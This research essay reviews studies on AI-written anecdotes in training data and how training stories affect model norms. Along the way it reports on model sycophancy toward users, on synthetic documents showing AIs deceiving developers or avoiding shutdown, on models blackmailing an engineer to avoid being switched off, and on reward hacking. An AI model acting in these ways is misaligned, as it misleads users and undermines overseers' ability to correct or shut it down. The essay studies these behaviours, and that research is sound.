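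A model learns from fewer human stories about any particular situation than the size of its corpus suggests, so a modest number of invented ones can outweigh them. But AI's share of web text may be a poor guide to its share of stories, because much of the AI text is on business pages and in articles, and the detector found almost none in the recent Reddit comments.

The uncertainty matters most for narrow kinds of story. If AI wrote 6% of the stories in a training set, a plot would have to be about 16 times as common among AI-written stories as among human ones for AI to have written half the stories with that plot. If AI wrote 31%, the plot would have to be only slightly more than twice as common.

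## Whether AI-written stories carry different norms

The share of AI-written stories in a training set matters only to the extent that they differ from human-written ones. They could differ in which conflicts they describe, how the conflicts end, who gets the blame and how much readers disagree. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of human-written and AI-written AITA posts on these points, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from web pages in general, short fiction, and the verdicts and advice that models give on real dilemmas.

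### The tone of the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, using a method meant to approximate a random draw from the public web. They took the longest paragraph on each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran the AI-text detector Pangram on it. By mid-2025, Pangram classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

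They then tested six common beliefs about what AI text does to the web. For each belief, they took a monthly measurement and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. They also asked US adults whether they held each belief.

| Belief | Monthly measurement | Correlation with AI share | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are narrowing | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) | 60.9% |
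| Writing is more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) | 72.0% |
| Factual errors are more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 (p = 0.27) | 75.1% |
| Everyone writes in the same style | Similarity in style between pages | 0.24 (p = 0.17) | 83.0% |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) | 69.9% |
| Text is longer and emptier | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) | 60.7% |

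Only the first two correlations are statistically significant. The AI pages also differed from the other pages in the same two respects. They were 33% more similar to one another in meaning (0.0701 against 0.0526, where 1 means identical), and their positive sentiment scores averaged 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the other pages.

A cheerful page doesn't necessarily carry different norms. The program that scored sentiment was trained on tweets and read only the first 500 characters of each text. A roofing contractor's welcome message would score as positive without expressing any view on how to treat other people. AI text is especially common on .com sites, so the kinds of page that people use AI to write could explain much of the gap in tone. A fairer test for everyday norms would compare AI-written complaints with human-written ones.

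The monthly correlations can't show that AI caused the change either. AI's share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose over the same months will correlate with it. If online shops made up a growing part of the web, for example, cheerful pages would have become more common even without AI. And someone who had a chatbot write a cheerful page might otherwise have written an equally cheerful one by hand.

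The nonsignificant results are just as limited. With 33 monthly points, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the 0.24 for style doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The paper also describes its style measure in two ways, as a comparison of writing-style embeddings and as the overlap in three-character sequences. The second would probably miss a shared narrative voice.

For a model in training, the mix of text matters more than what caused it. If 70% of AI pages and 34% of other pages are positive, and AI pages make up 35% of the web, then about 47% of all pages are positive. The effect on similarity would be much smaller, because only about one pair of pages in eight would consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs, average similarity across the web would rise by about 4%.

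### Whether writing is converging

The similarity result is part of a wider dispute over homogenization, or whether AI makes people's writing and thinking more alike. Researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then average the cosine of the angle between each pair of embeddings. A higher average is supposed to mean that people are writing more similar things.

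In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (November 2026), Liu and Shu showed that cosine similarity between embeddings can be badly misleading as a measure of how alike people write, because it also rises with text length. They re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had concluded that conservatives on Reddit's r/AskConservatives began to write more alike after late 2022, while left-leaning users of r/AskALiberal changed far less. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long comments to ten words and then to progressively longer extracts. Length alone raised average similarity from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times the size of the shift reported among conservatives.

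The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. In the original analysis, the end of that decline was mistaken for the start of a convergence. Liu and Shu checked this by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed all information about its author, date and topic. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between the two groups. When Liu and Shu controlled for length, the difference disappeared, and neither group had become more uniform after ChatGPT.

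This weakens Dolezal and colleagues' monthly correlation more than the 33% gap they found between AI pages and other pages. Liu's earlier study used an embedding program that was not trained to judge similarity, whereas Dolezal and colleagues used one built for the purpose. Such programs are safer, but text length can still affect their scores. Liu and Shu tried two of them on Reddit comments and found that length barely affected one and strongly affected the other. They consider these programs low-risk for comparing groups of text at one time and riskier for tracking change over time. A difference in paragraph length could still account for part of the 33% gap.

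Liu and Shu also rechecked an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from an AI. Those stories were more alike than the stories of people who worked alone, and this result held with every embedding program. Taking ideas from AI can therefore make people's stories more alike, even though neither camp on the two forums became more uniform after ChatGPT's release.

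*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) offers an explanation that would fit both results. Burtch studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. After ChatGPT came out, the submissions grew more alike in details such as variable names, but he found no convergence in how contestants approached the problem. He suggests this is because contestants choose their own approach and leave the routine details to the AI.

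The same reasoning applies to personal stories. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up the kennel story supplies the neighbour, the dog and the bill and leaves only the wording to the chatbot, while someone who asks for "a story about an awful neighbour" leaves it almost everything. If Burtch is right, true stories polished by AI should differ from other human stories mainly in style, while invented ones could also differ in what happens and who is to blame. The comparison with Kaggle may understate the risk for invented stories, because its competitors win by finding a better approach than their rivals, whereas someone posting for karma can do well by repeating a plot that recently worked.

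### How invented stories end

Research on fiction gives some idea of what models write when they can choose the events. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories from r/WritingPrompts with stories by ten models. Human judges and three automatic methods rated the models' stories as more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models tended to write a generic average story, which might resemble any one human story, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of a human collection. Telling the models what to avoid or making their output more random did little to increase the variety.

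The endings differ too. Most of the human-written stories in *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) left something about their characters unresolved. The models' characters more often reached a definite conclusion and were more likely to change during the story, for instance from sadness to joy. The paper suggests that such characters help convey a moral lesson. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites findings that models' stories are uniformly positive, with less emotional intensity and less surprising endings than human stories.

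GPT-4o-mini's stories in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* are an extreme case. The protagonist resolves the conflict by organising the community, no character develops, and the village becomes a beacon of hope. People already publish such stories. The paper cites Gathertales.com, a site that promises tales from many cultures and times, where most of the stories appear to be fully AI-generated.

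In a version of the kennel story written this way, the neighbour might apologise, the two women might draw up a dog-minding rota, and both might learn something about communication. AITA posts usually end before anyone has reconciled, because the poster wants to know who was right. A model that learned from enough stories that end in reconciliation could overestimate how often a frank talk repairs a quarrel.

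That guess about anecdotes is based on fiction, and the two may differ. A chatbot asked for an AITA post will probably copy the forum's conventions, including the open question at the end. Tidy endings are more likely in blog posts and articles, where the format lets the writer add a lesson.

### Whom models blame

AI-written replies to a story add the model's own judgements to the web. In the closest comparison with people, Russo and colleagues put each of 1,618 AITA dilemmas to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of answers that called the conduct acceptable. For the GPT models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. With a gap of that size, if 60% of people call someone's conduct acceptable, the model does so either 35% or 85% of the time. Pooling answers from different models reduced the average gap to 22 points.

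The gap was small on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but it grew to about 34 points for the GPT models on those that split people evenly. So models reproduce people's verdicts fairly well on easy dilemmas but lose much of the disagreement on hard ones. That is a problem for the record of norms, because hard cases show the limits of what people accept.

Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. On a scale from 0, where every reason appeals to the same value, to 1, where reasons spread evenly over all values, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. This seems to depend partly on what the models are asked to do. When Russo and colleagues gave them profiles of the values that people cite on each topic, alignment with people improved by 64.3%. But someone who pastes a chatbot's reply into a thread is unlikely to have given it such a profile.

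The comparison has a weakness, because people judged the original posts and the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* suggests that retelling affects models' verdicts considerably. In that study, four models judged 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and AI-rewritten versions of them. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text twice. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%, and retelling it in the third person changed 27.3%. Some of the gap that Russo and colleagues found may therefore come from the retelling.

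The way someone asks has an even larger effect. When required to give a verdict and then explain it, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When given only the story, with no instructions, they did so in 9.2% of cases, mostly offering support and practical advice and often giving no verdict. The sample was balanced across types of verdict, so neither percentage measures how often models would blame posters on AITA itself, and the study didn't compare the models with people. But the difference does mean that one model can add quite different norms to the record, depending on whether someone asks it to judge a story or just shows it one.

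Whom models blame also depends on gender. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) started from 11,270 AITA posts on which readers largely agreed, and varied the genders of the poster and the other party. The models favoured women. Earlier research on AITA found that human readers were more likely to blame posters who described themselves as men, so the models may be repeating a bias the forum already had.

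### Siding with the user

The best-documented difference between models and people is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 AITA posts in which the community had blamed the poster. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, and they sided with the poster in 51% of the AITA posts.

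The 49% figure looks like a gap in percentage points, because it is close to the average for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47). On AITA, the human rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the community had blamed the poster. Any disagreement with the community, whatever the reason, then counts as siding with the user. The method of measurement also matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalysed 14,375 of the responses and found that a model's one-word verdict matched the judgement implied by its longer answer only 72.1% of the time.

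Models criticize users less readily than strangers. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 AITA posts twice, first asking for comments on "the narrator" and then presenting the same post as a message from the user. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with the narrator in 94% of posts, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 58%. When the narrator was the user, Claude held back 27.7% of its criticisms, the smallest share of any model, and Meta's Llama held back 46.3%. Models generally held back more when told that the user had lately been lonely or distressed.

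A chatbot's memory can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) found that profiles built from two weeks of a person's chats raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement in personal advice by 45%, but did not significantly change GPT-5.1's.

Newer models still tend to side with the narrator. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 AITA conflicts. Each conflict was told once by the original poster and once by the other party, and the researchers counted how often a model cleared both narrators. The ordinary chat apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces, which matters here because people who want help with a Reddit post mostly use the apps. DeepSeek's model was an exception,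 clearing both narrators in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface but in 43% through the app.

Clearing both sides isn't always flattery. In one version of a test pair, a 15-year-old complains that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother describes a "much-needed night" with her colleagues. A human reader who saw only one version might well clear its narrator. AITA's voters, who also hear only one side, cleared 72% of posters in Reagle's tabulation. The test has no human votes on the flipped stories, so it can't show how much more lenient the models are than people.

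Sycophancy can enter the record when a chatbot helps someone write a post, because it may accept the person's account of the quarrel and make it more persuasive. An earlier study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found that models accepted the assumptions behind a request for advice 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The chatbot's replies would also add lenient verdicts if somebody posted them. Sycophancy can also change what people do before they write anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI afterwards rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a more critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

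But sycophancy towards users is weak evidence about the stories a model invents, because the narrator of an invented story is a character rather than the user. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can be quite severe towards people they aren't talking to, so a chatbot might reply leniently to users and still write stern stories.

### Advice that people prefer

AI advice can differ from human advice without being worse. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two highly rated human replies to each of 50 requests for help on r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline. The raters were 161 people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers, and they didn't know who had written each reply. They rated both models above the top-voted human comments for effectiveness, clarity, warmth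 and fit to the person's situation. The models' lead in the rankings grew when the raters considered benefits over several months.

GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, though raters found it somewhat more eager to please. In a second experiment, with 49 raters, the researchers had an AI revise both human and AI replies. Human replies that the AI revised without expert guidance ranked best overall. The revisions lengthened these replies from an average of about 113 words to 317, so thoroughness or length may explain some of their appeal.

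This study measured the quality of advice and provides little evidence about blame. A problem like not being able to get out of bed on time usually doesn't involve a second person with a different version of events. People did like the AI advice, which is a reason to expect it to spread. La Cava and colleagues' finding that flagged comments on r/relationship_advice tended to get more votes supports the same expectation.

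### Bland stories and outrage stories

The models in these studies mostly wrote in their usual style, which is warm and positive and tends toward resolution. Many of the AI stories that do well on Reddit are probably different. The May 2025 post that reached Reddit's front page, which psychologists thought AI had very likely written, was about an affair and a public reckoning. People who want votes can ask a model for a story about betrayal and post the most inflammatory of several drafts. The argumentative AI comments on r/changemyview show that a prompt can easily override a chatbot's usual style.

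Synthetic anecdotes therefore come in at least two kinds, which may distort the record of human norms in opposite directions. Bland ones suggest that people are reasonable, that talking helps and that the narrator should usually compromise a little. Outrage stories suggest, for example, that a sister-in-law really is trying to ruin the wedding and that cutting her off is a proportionate response. A model trained on outrage stories might be too quick to interpret ordinary thoughtlessness as malice.

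An average can hide both effects. In a hypothetical training set, 80% of the stories are written by humans, 10% are bland AI stories and 10% are AI outrage stories.

| How the quarrel ends | Human | Bland AI | Outrage AI | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator gives in | 30% | 60% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Compromise, or no resolution | 50% | 35% | 10% | 44.5% |
| Narrator triumphs | 20% | 5% | 85% | 25% |

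With the AI stories included, triumphs are a quarter more common, and compromises and unresolved quarrels are rarer. A researcher who checked only how often narrators give in would miss these changes, because the effects of the bland stories and the outrage stories on that rate nearly cancel out. The two kinds may also appear in different places. If bland stories collect on blogs and outrage stories on advice forums, a model could learn a different distortion from each.

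Bland stories and outrage stories could both reduce the amount of disagreement in the record. A bland story gives readers little to argue about, and an outrage story has such an obvious villain that nearly everyone votes NTA. In the kennel thread, by contrast, the poster had a decent case, but a quarter of the readers still thought she should have phoned first. Human hoaxers often tried to divide their readers, as CartoonsHateHer did with her wedding posts, and a chatbot could do the same if someone asked it to. Nobody has counted how many AI-written stories online are bland, outrageous or divisive, so it is unknown whether they increase or reduce disagreement in the record overall.

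## Whether stories in training data change how a model behaves

A model can learn that a kind of story is common without acting on it. For example, its training text contains thousands of murder mysteries, but assistants don't recommend murder. The differences between human and AI-written stories therefore matter only if they change what a finished assistant does or advises.

A search found no experiment that varied the human moral stories in pretraining data and then measured which norms the models followed. The closest experiments varied documents about AI systems. They leave little doubt that pretraining text can change a model's choices, but the effect is often narrow, and post-training can cancel or reverse it.

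### Training models on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on accounts of AIs that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then trained them on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses better or more specialised text.

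The four main models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of documents, which were replaced with others. The bad-example model got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI does something its developers would not want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The good-example model got the same proportion of documents in which an AI faces similar temptations but behaves well.

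The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 questions, the researchers had language models write documents about very similar situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents with a bad outcome and as many with a good one. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether what a model learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

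The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action, before and after post-training. The last two rows are for extra models that received the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

| Text about AI | Matched, before | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
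| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples in a final short stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Before post-training, the good examples had by far the largest effect of the four main conditions, and the effect carried over almost fully to the unmatched questions. Bad examples throughout pretraining raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% on matched questions and made no difference on unmatched ones. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, so what people ordinarily write about AI had apparently pushed the baseline model towards bad choices.

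Each mixture got only one training run. The rise from 45% to 51% could partly be chance variation between runs, but the fall to 9% is much too large for that.

### The bad examples that helped

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The good-example model kept most of its advantage. Surprisingly, the bad-example model ended up choosing the bad action less often than the baseline, at 27% against 35%.

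Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. Earlier research on toxic text suggests the same. If this applies to anecdotes, post-training could more easily stop a model trained on many outrage stories from assuming malice too readily, but only if developers targeted that tendency.

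The last two rows of the table make this result less reassuring. When the bad examples came only in midtraining, the model chose the bad action on 67% of matched questions and 60% of unmatched ones, and its rate stayed well above the baseline after post-training. This model was trained on about a tenth as many synthetic documents as the model that had them throughout training. They made up about 1% of the midtraining text in both models, so a higher concentration can't explain the difference. Concentration could explain it for the final short stage, where half of the billion tokens were synthetic.

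If text seen late in training has more influence on a model, synthetic anecdotes are a greater concern. AI-written stories are newer than most human ones, and developers tend to save text they consider high-quality for the last stage of training. A grader that favours smooth prose could select invented stories for that stage.

But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that early exposure mattered more. They had a language model write first-person moral reflections, averaging 53 tokens, based on a written list of principles. They inserted these into about 10% of the documents in a training set of 500 billion tokens. A document and its reflection look a little like an advice thread, where the document is the scenario and the reflection gives a verdict and reasons.

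Models of 3 billion parameters that got the reflections from the start made fewer risky choices on unfamiliar moral dilemmas, even after post-training. They also ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while models without early reflections put learning and creativity first. Models that got the same reflections only at the end did no better on the dilemmas than models that got none. The gap between models that got the reflections early and those that got them late was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text.

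The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Before post-training, late documents had the largest effect on Tice and colleagues' models. After post-training, the best model trained on unfiltered text was the one that had good examples throughout, at 13%, compared with 24% for good examples only in midtraining and 15% for good examples only in the final short stage. That is compatible with early examples having longer-lasting effects. But the effects of the late bad examples also lasted, and nobody has a good explanation for the whole pattern.

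Minder and colleagues also post-trained their models on answers that contained the same style of reflection. The benefits shrank when they used ordinary answers instead. Anonymous stories from the web aren't followed by matching post-training, so they probably have less effect than the reflections did.

### From AI characters to neighbours

The results for AI characters may not carry over to anecdotes about people. Tice and colleagues addressed their models as AI systems during the test, so the training documents described the character that the models had to play. The woman with the kennel bill is not that character, so a model can learn from her story how neighbours treat each other, and perhaps what advice she would get, without learning anything about how an assistant should behave.

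The models were also trained on 2,800 documents about each test situation, more than all but the most popular Reddit plots would supply. A choice between two labelled actions is much easier to measure than advice, in which an assistant can shift the blame slightly by changing a few words. The models hardly differed on standard scales of general personality traits such as agreeableness.

The influence seems to weaken as the documents get less like the test. Tice and colleagues added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked far less well than the targeted documents. They point out that much of a novel is scenery and plot, and that a raft trip has little in common with a decision about shutting down an AI. Nearly every line of an AITA post is about who did what to whom, so models may learn conduct more efficiently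 from these posts than from novels.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the best test of how broadly the effects of such documents generalize. The company trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on either 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents or 230,000 of the bad ones. It then trained these copies, and one that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training.

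On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps between them were smaller. In most of the more realistic chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents got similar results, at least as good as those of the model trained on neither. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the models, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly.

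If anecdotes work like that, training a model on many invented stories about wedding quarrels would make it more likely to recognize such quarrels and distort its estimates of which situations are common, but would have little effect on whom it blames.

### Advice and the reasons behind it

Anthropic got stronger results with material somewhat closer to everyday stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being switched off. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Anthropic's written principles significantly reduced such misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

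The researchers also tried about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Many were about awkward exchanges with ordinary users. Adding them to the other documents lowered misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This is some evidence that undramatic stories can affect behaviour in dramatic situations, which matters because most anecdotes are undramatic.

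The dataset most like an advice thread had 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on it reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

Training examples seem to have reduced misconduct much more when they included the assistant's reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant avoided the unethical action, its misconduct rate fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

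If AI-written verdicts filled the web, the verdicts might therefore do less harm than the narrow range of reasons that Russo and colleagues found in models' answers. But the Anthropic conversations were chosen for post-training, and Claude rewrote them to fit the company's principles. Anecdotes in a web crawl aren't selected or rewritten with that care, and nobody tested whether the trained models judged neighbours differently.

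Commentary without a story can also have an effect, though its direction is hard to predict. In preliminary work described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The documents did not demonstrate cheating, but training on them could increase or decrease how much the models cheated. A thread of complaints about entitled neighbours might likewise teach a model to expect entitlement or to condemn it.

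*Alignment midtraining for animals* applies this method to a norm that isn't about AI. It trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on documents about compassion for animals after the model's main pretraining. The paper doesn't settle when to add such documents. Material that a model learns last may be more prominent in its memory, but mixing it in throughout pretraining might work better. The method could easily be adapted to norms about neighbours.

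### Eleven words and a lighthouse

A small share of text can shift an average in the training data only by a limited amount, as the earlier arithmetic on mixing stories shows. That limit does not apply to what a finished assistant writes, because post-training can greatly amplify a preference that was rare in the data.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, 5,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. Just over half included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

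Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the words in the public training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. The words were rare in the pretraining text, and only 3.8% of the nearly 79,000 stories in the post-training data contained any of them. That share rose in the later steps of post-training, from 3% in the example conversations to 8% in the preference data and 11% in the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets a score for each.

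Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small set of stories can have a disproportionate influence. They suspect that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which are plentiful in the other stories, and that lighthouses are a safe alternative. But they inferred this cause from word counts and didn't retrain the model without the 3.8% to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. The training data of the other three models isn't public.

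The study is also about names and settings, which carry no norms by themselves. A request for a story about an awful neighbour already limits the setting and makes a lighthouse unlikely. Still, if models return to the same setting, they may well return to the same ways of ending a quarrel, and those endings could be just as rare in stories written by people.

### How post-training enlarges and hides differences

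Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a standard formula for the ideal outcome of reward-based post-training, which shows how such enlargement can happen. For two possible answers it reduces to

new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the reward is the score training gives an answer. Suppose a model writes a lighthouse story 4% of the time and β times the difference in reward is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by 148, so the model writes one 86% of the time.

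By the same formula, post-training can also reduce the disagreement in a model's answers. If a model gives NTA a probability of 0.7 and YTA 0.3 on the kennel thread, and post-training favours NTA with a product of only 3, the probability of NTA rises to 0.98. The model had learned that readers were divided, but a person who asks it for a verdict would almost always get NTA.

Post-training can also hide the influence of synthetic anecdotes. In the earlier invented example, these anecdotes raised the share of pet-minding stories in which the narrator gives in from 30% to 50%. Suppose two models advise giving in at those two rates, and both then go through post-training that favours giving in, again with a product of 3. Their rates rise to 89.6% and 95.3%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 6, although the ratio between the two models' odds stays the same. If post-training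 favours neither answer, the whole 20-point gap remains.

Real training only approximates this ideal, so Dierking and colleagues also ran experiments. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first. They trained three models towards one side, then tested them on new questions. Two areas of life, work and family, appeared only in the test.

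When trained on example answers in the ordinary way, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the models also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side. Training them only to recognise this restored much of the lost ability, and they mostly still chose the trained side by default.

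Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, and they warn that it doesn't represent the many aims of a commercial assistant. The result still supports the view that the effect is small. Synthetic anecdotes threaten, among other things, the record of how people split on close cases, and heavy post-training can remove much of what a model learns from that record even if every story in it is true.

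### When the earlier lesson survives

Whether a norm from pretraining lasts seems to depend mainly on whether later training contradicts it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then measured how much contrary training it takes to undo such an effect.

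Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then gave all the models general instruction-following training and 8,192 worked examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't indicate which motive was right.

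When the two motives later pointed to different crews, a large model that had trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter favored. The retrained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

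Asking a model about a norm may not show whether the model follows it, because a model can describe a norm correctly and endorse it while doing something else.

The general training in following instructions, which had nothing to do with crews, did not erase the charter's influence. Similarly, when Tice and colleagues trained their models after post-training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the differences between the models remained. Later training on unrelated subjects apparently does not undo what the models learned earlier.

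For everyday norms, this supports the distortion view, because post-training probably includes few examples about matters like kennel bills. But general habits learned in post-training also affect these cases. An assistant that has learned to side with users may say the poster did nothing wrong, whatever its pretraining text contained, and the 2% result suggests that even a few examples of such flattery could be enough to teach this habit.

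The method of post-training matters too. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same uninformative task, the charter documents made much less difference. That fits OpenAI's finding that the effects of its documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Anthropic's principles survived reinforcement learning. The benefit may have lasted because their reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged.

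The crew experiment also has limits, since it took place in a fictional world with clear rules and used only one training run for most settings. Many other sources in the training text support a norm about neighbours, so it may be harder to overturn than an invented charter.

### Stories in a prompt

A story can also influence a model without training, because a model's answers depend on everything in the current conversation. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models grim stories before asking them questions from a standard test of moral judgement. Of the 300 stories, 100 were first-person accounts adapted from real murder cases, and 200 described more ordinary wrongs such as deceit or invasion of privacy.

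Accuracy fell by 12 to 31% on average. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% after the murder stories, while that of one Nvidia model barely changed. Most of the new errors involved ambiguous situations or vulnerable people, and accuracy fell less on questions with clear answers. First-person stories reduced accuracy more than third-person versions of the same events.

The main comparison was with no story at all, so some of the drop may come from the amount of extra text rather than its moral content. That explanation fits less well with the difference between first and third person, or with the finding that stories about mistreating vulnerable people caused the largest drop on questions about vulnerable people.

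This effect lasts only for the conversation, because the stories don't alter the model's parameters. A model trained on a story carries whatever it learned into every conversation, but usually in a much weaker form, since the story is one of many millions of documents. The study by Yu and colleagues is therefore poor evidence about pretraining, although people could easily cite it as proof that bad stories corrupt models.

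Synthetic anecdotes can also reach users through web search, which filters on training data would not prevent. Many assistants search the web before they answer. If someone asks about a kennel bill and the search returns three invented AITA posts, those first-person accounts go straight into the prompt.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train several models from scratch on the same general text and vary only the everyday stories. The first model would get no such stories, the second would get human stories from before ChatGPT, and the third would get the same human stories after a chatbot had polished them. The fourth would get stories that chatbots invented in response to the kinds of requests people actually make, including requests for stories that provoke outrage. The fifth would get those invented stories with replies from real people, to show whether human judgments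 in the replies compensate for the invented scenarios.

The test questions should be dilemmas that many people have voted on and that appear in none of the stories. Researchers could then compare how each model's verdicts split with how the human votes split, and also compare its reasons and its estimate of how common the situation is. They should ask for ordinary advice as well as verdicts, because models can answer the two quite differently. They would have to take every measurement before and after giving each model the same post-training.

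Researchers could also introduce a known distortion, such as making the narrator give in unusually often in the pet-minding stories alone. They could then check whether the model's advice changes only for pet-minding or for favours between neighbours in general.

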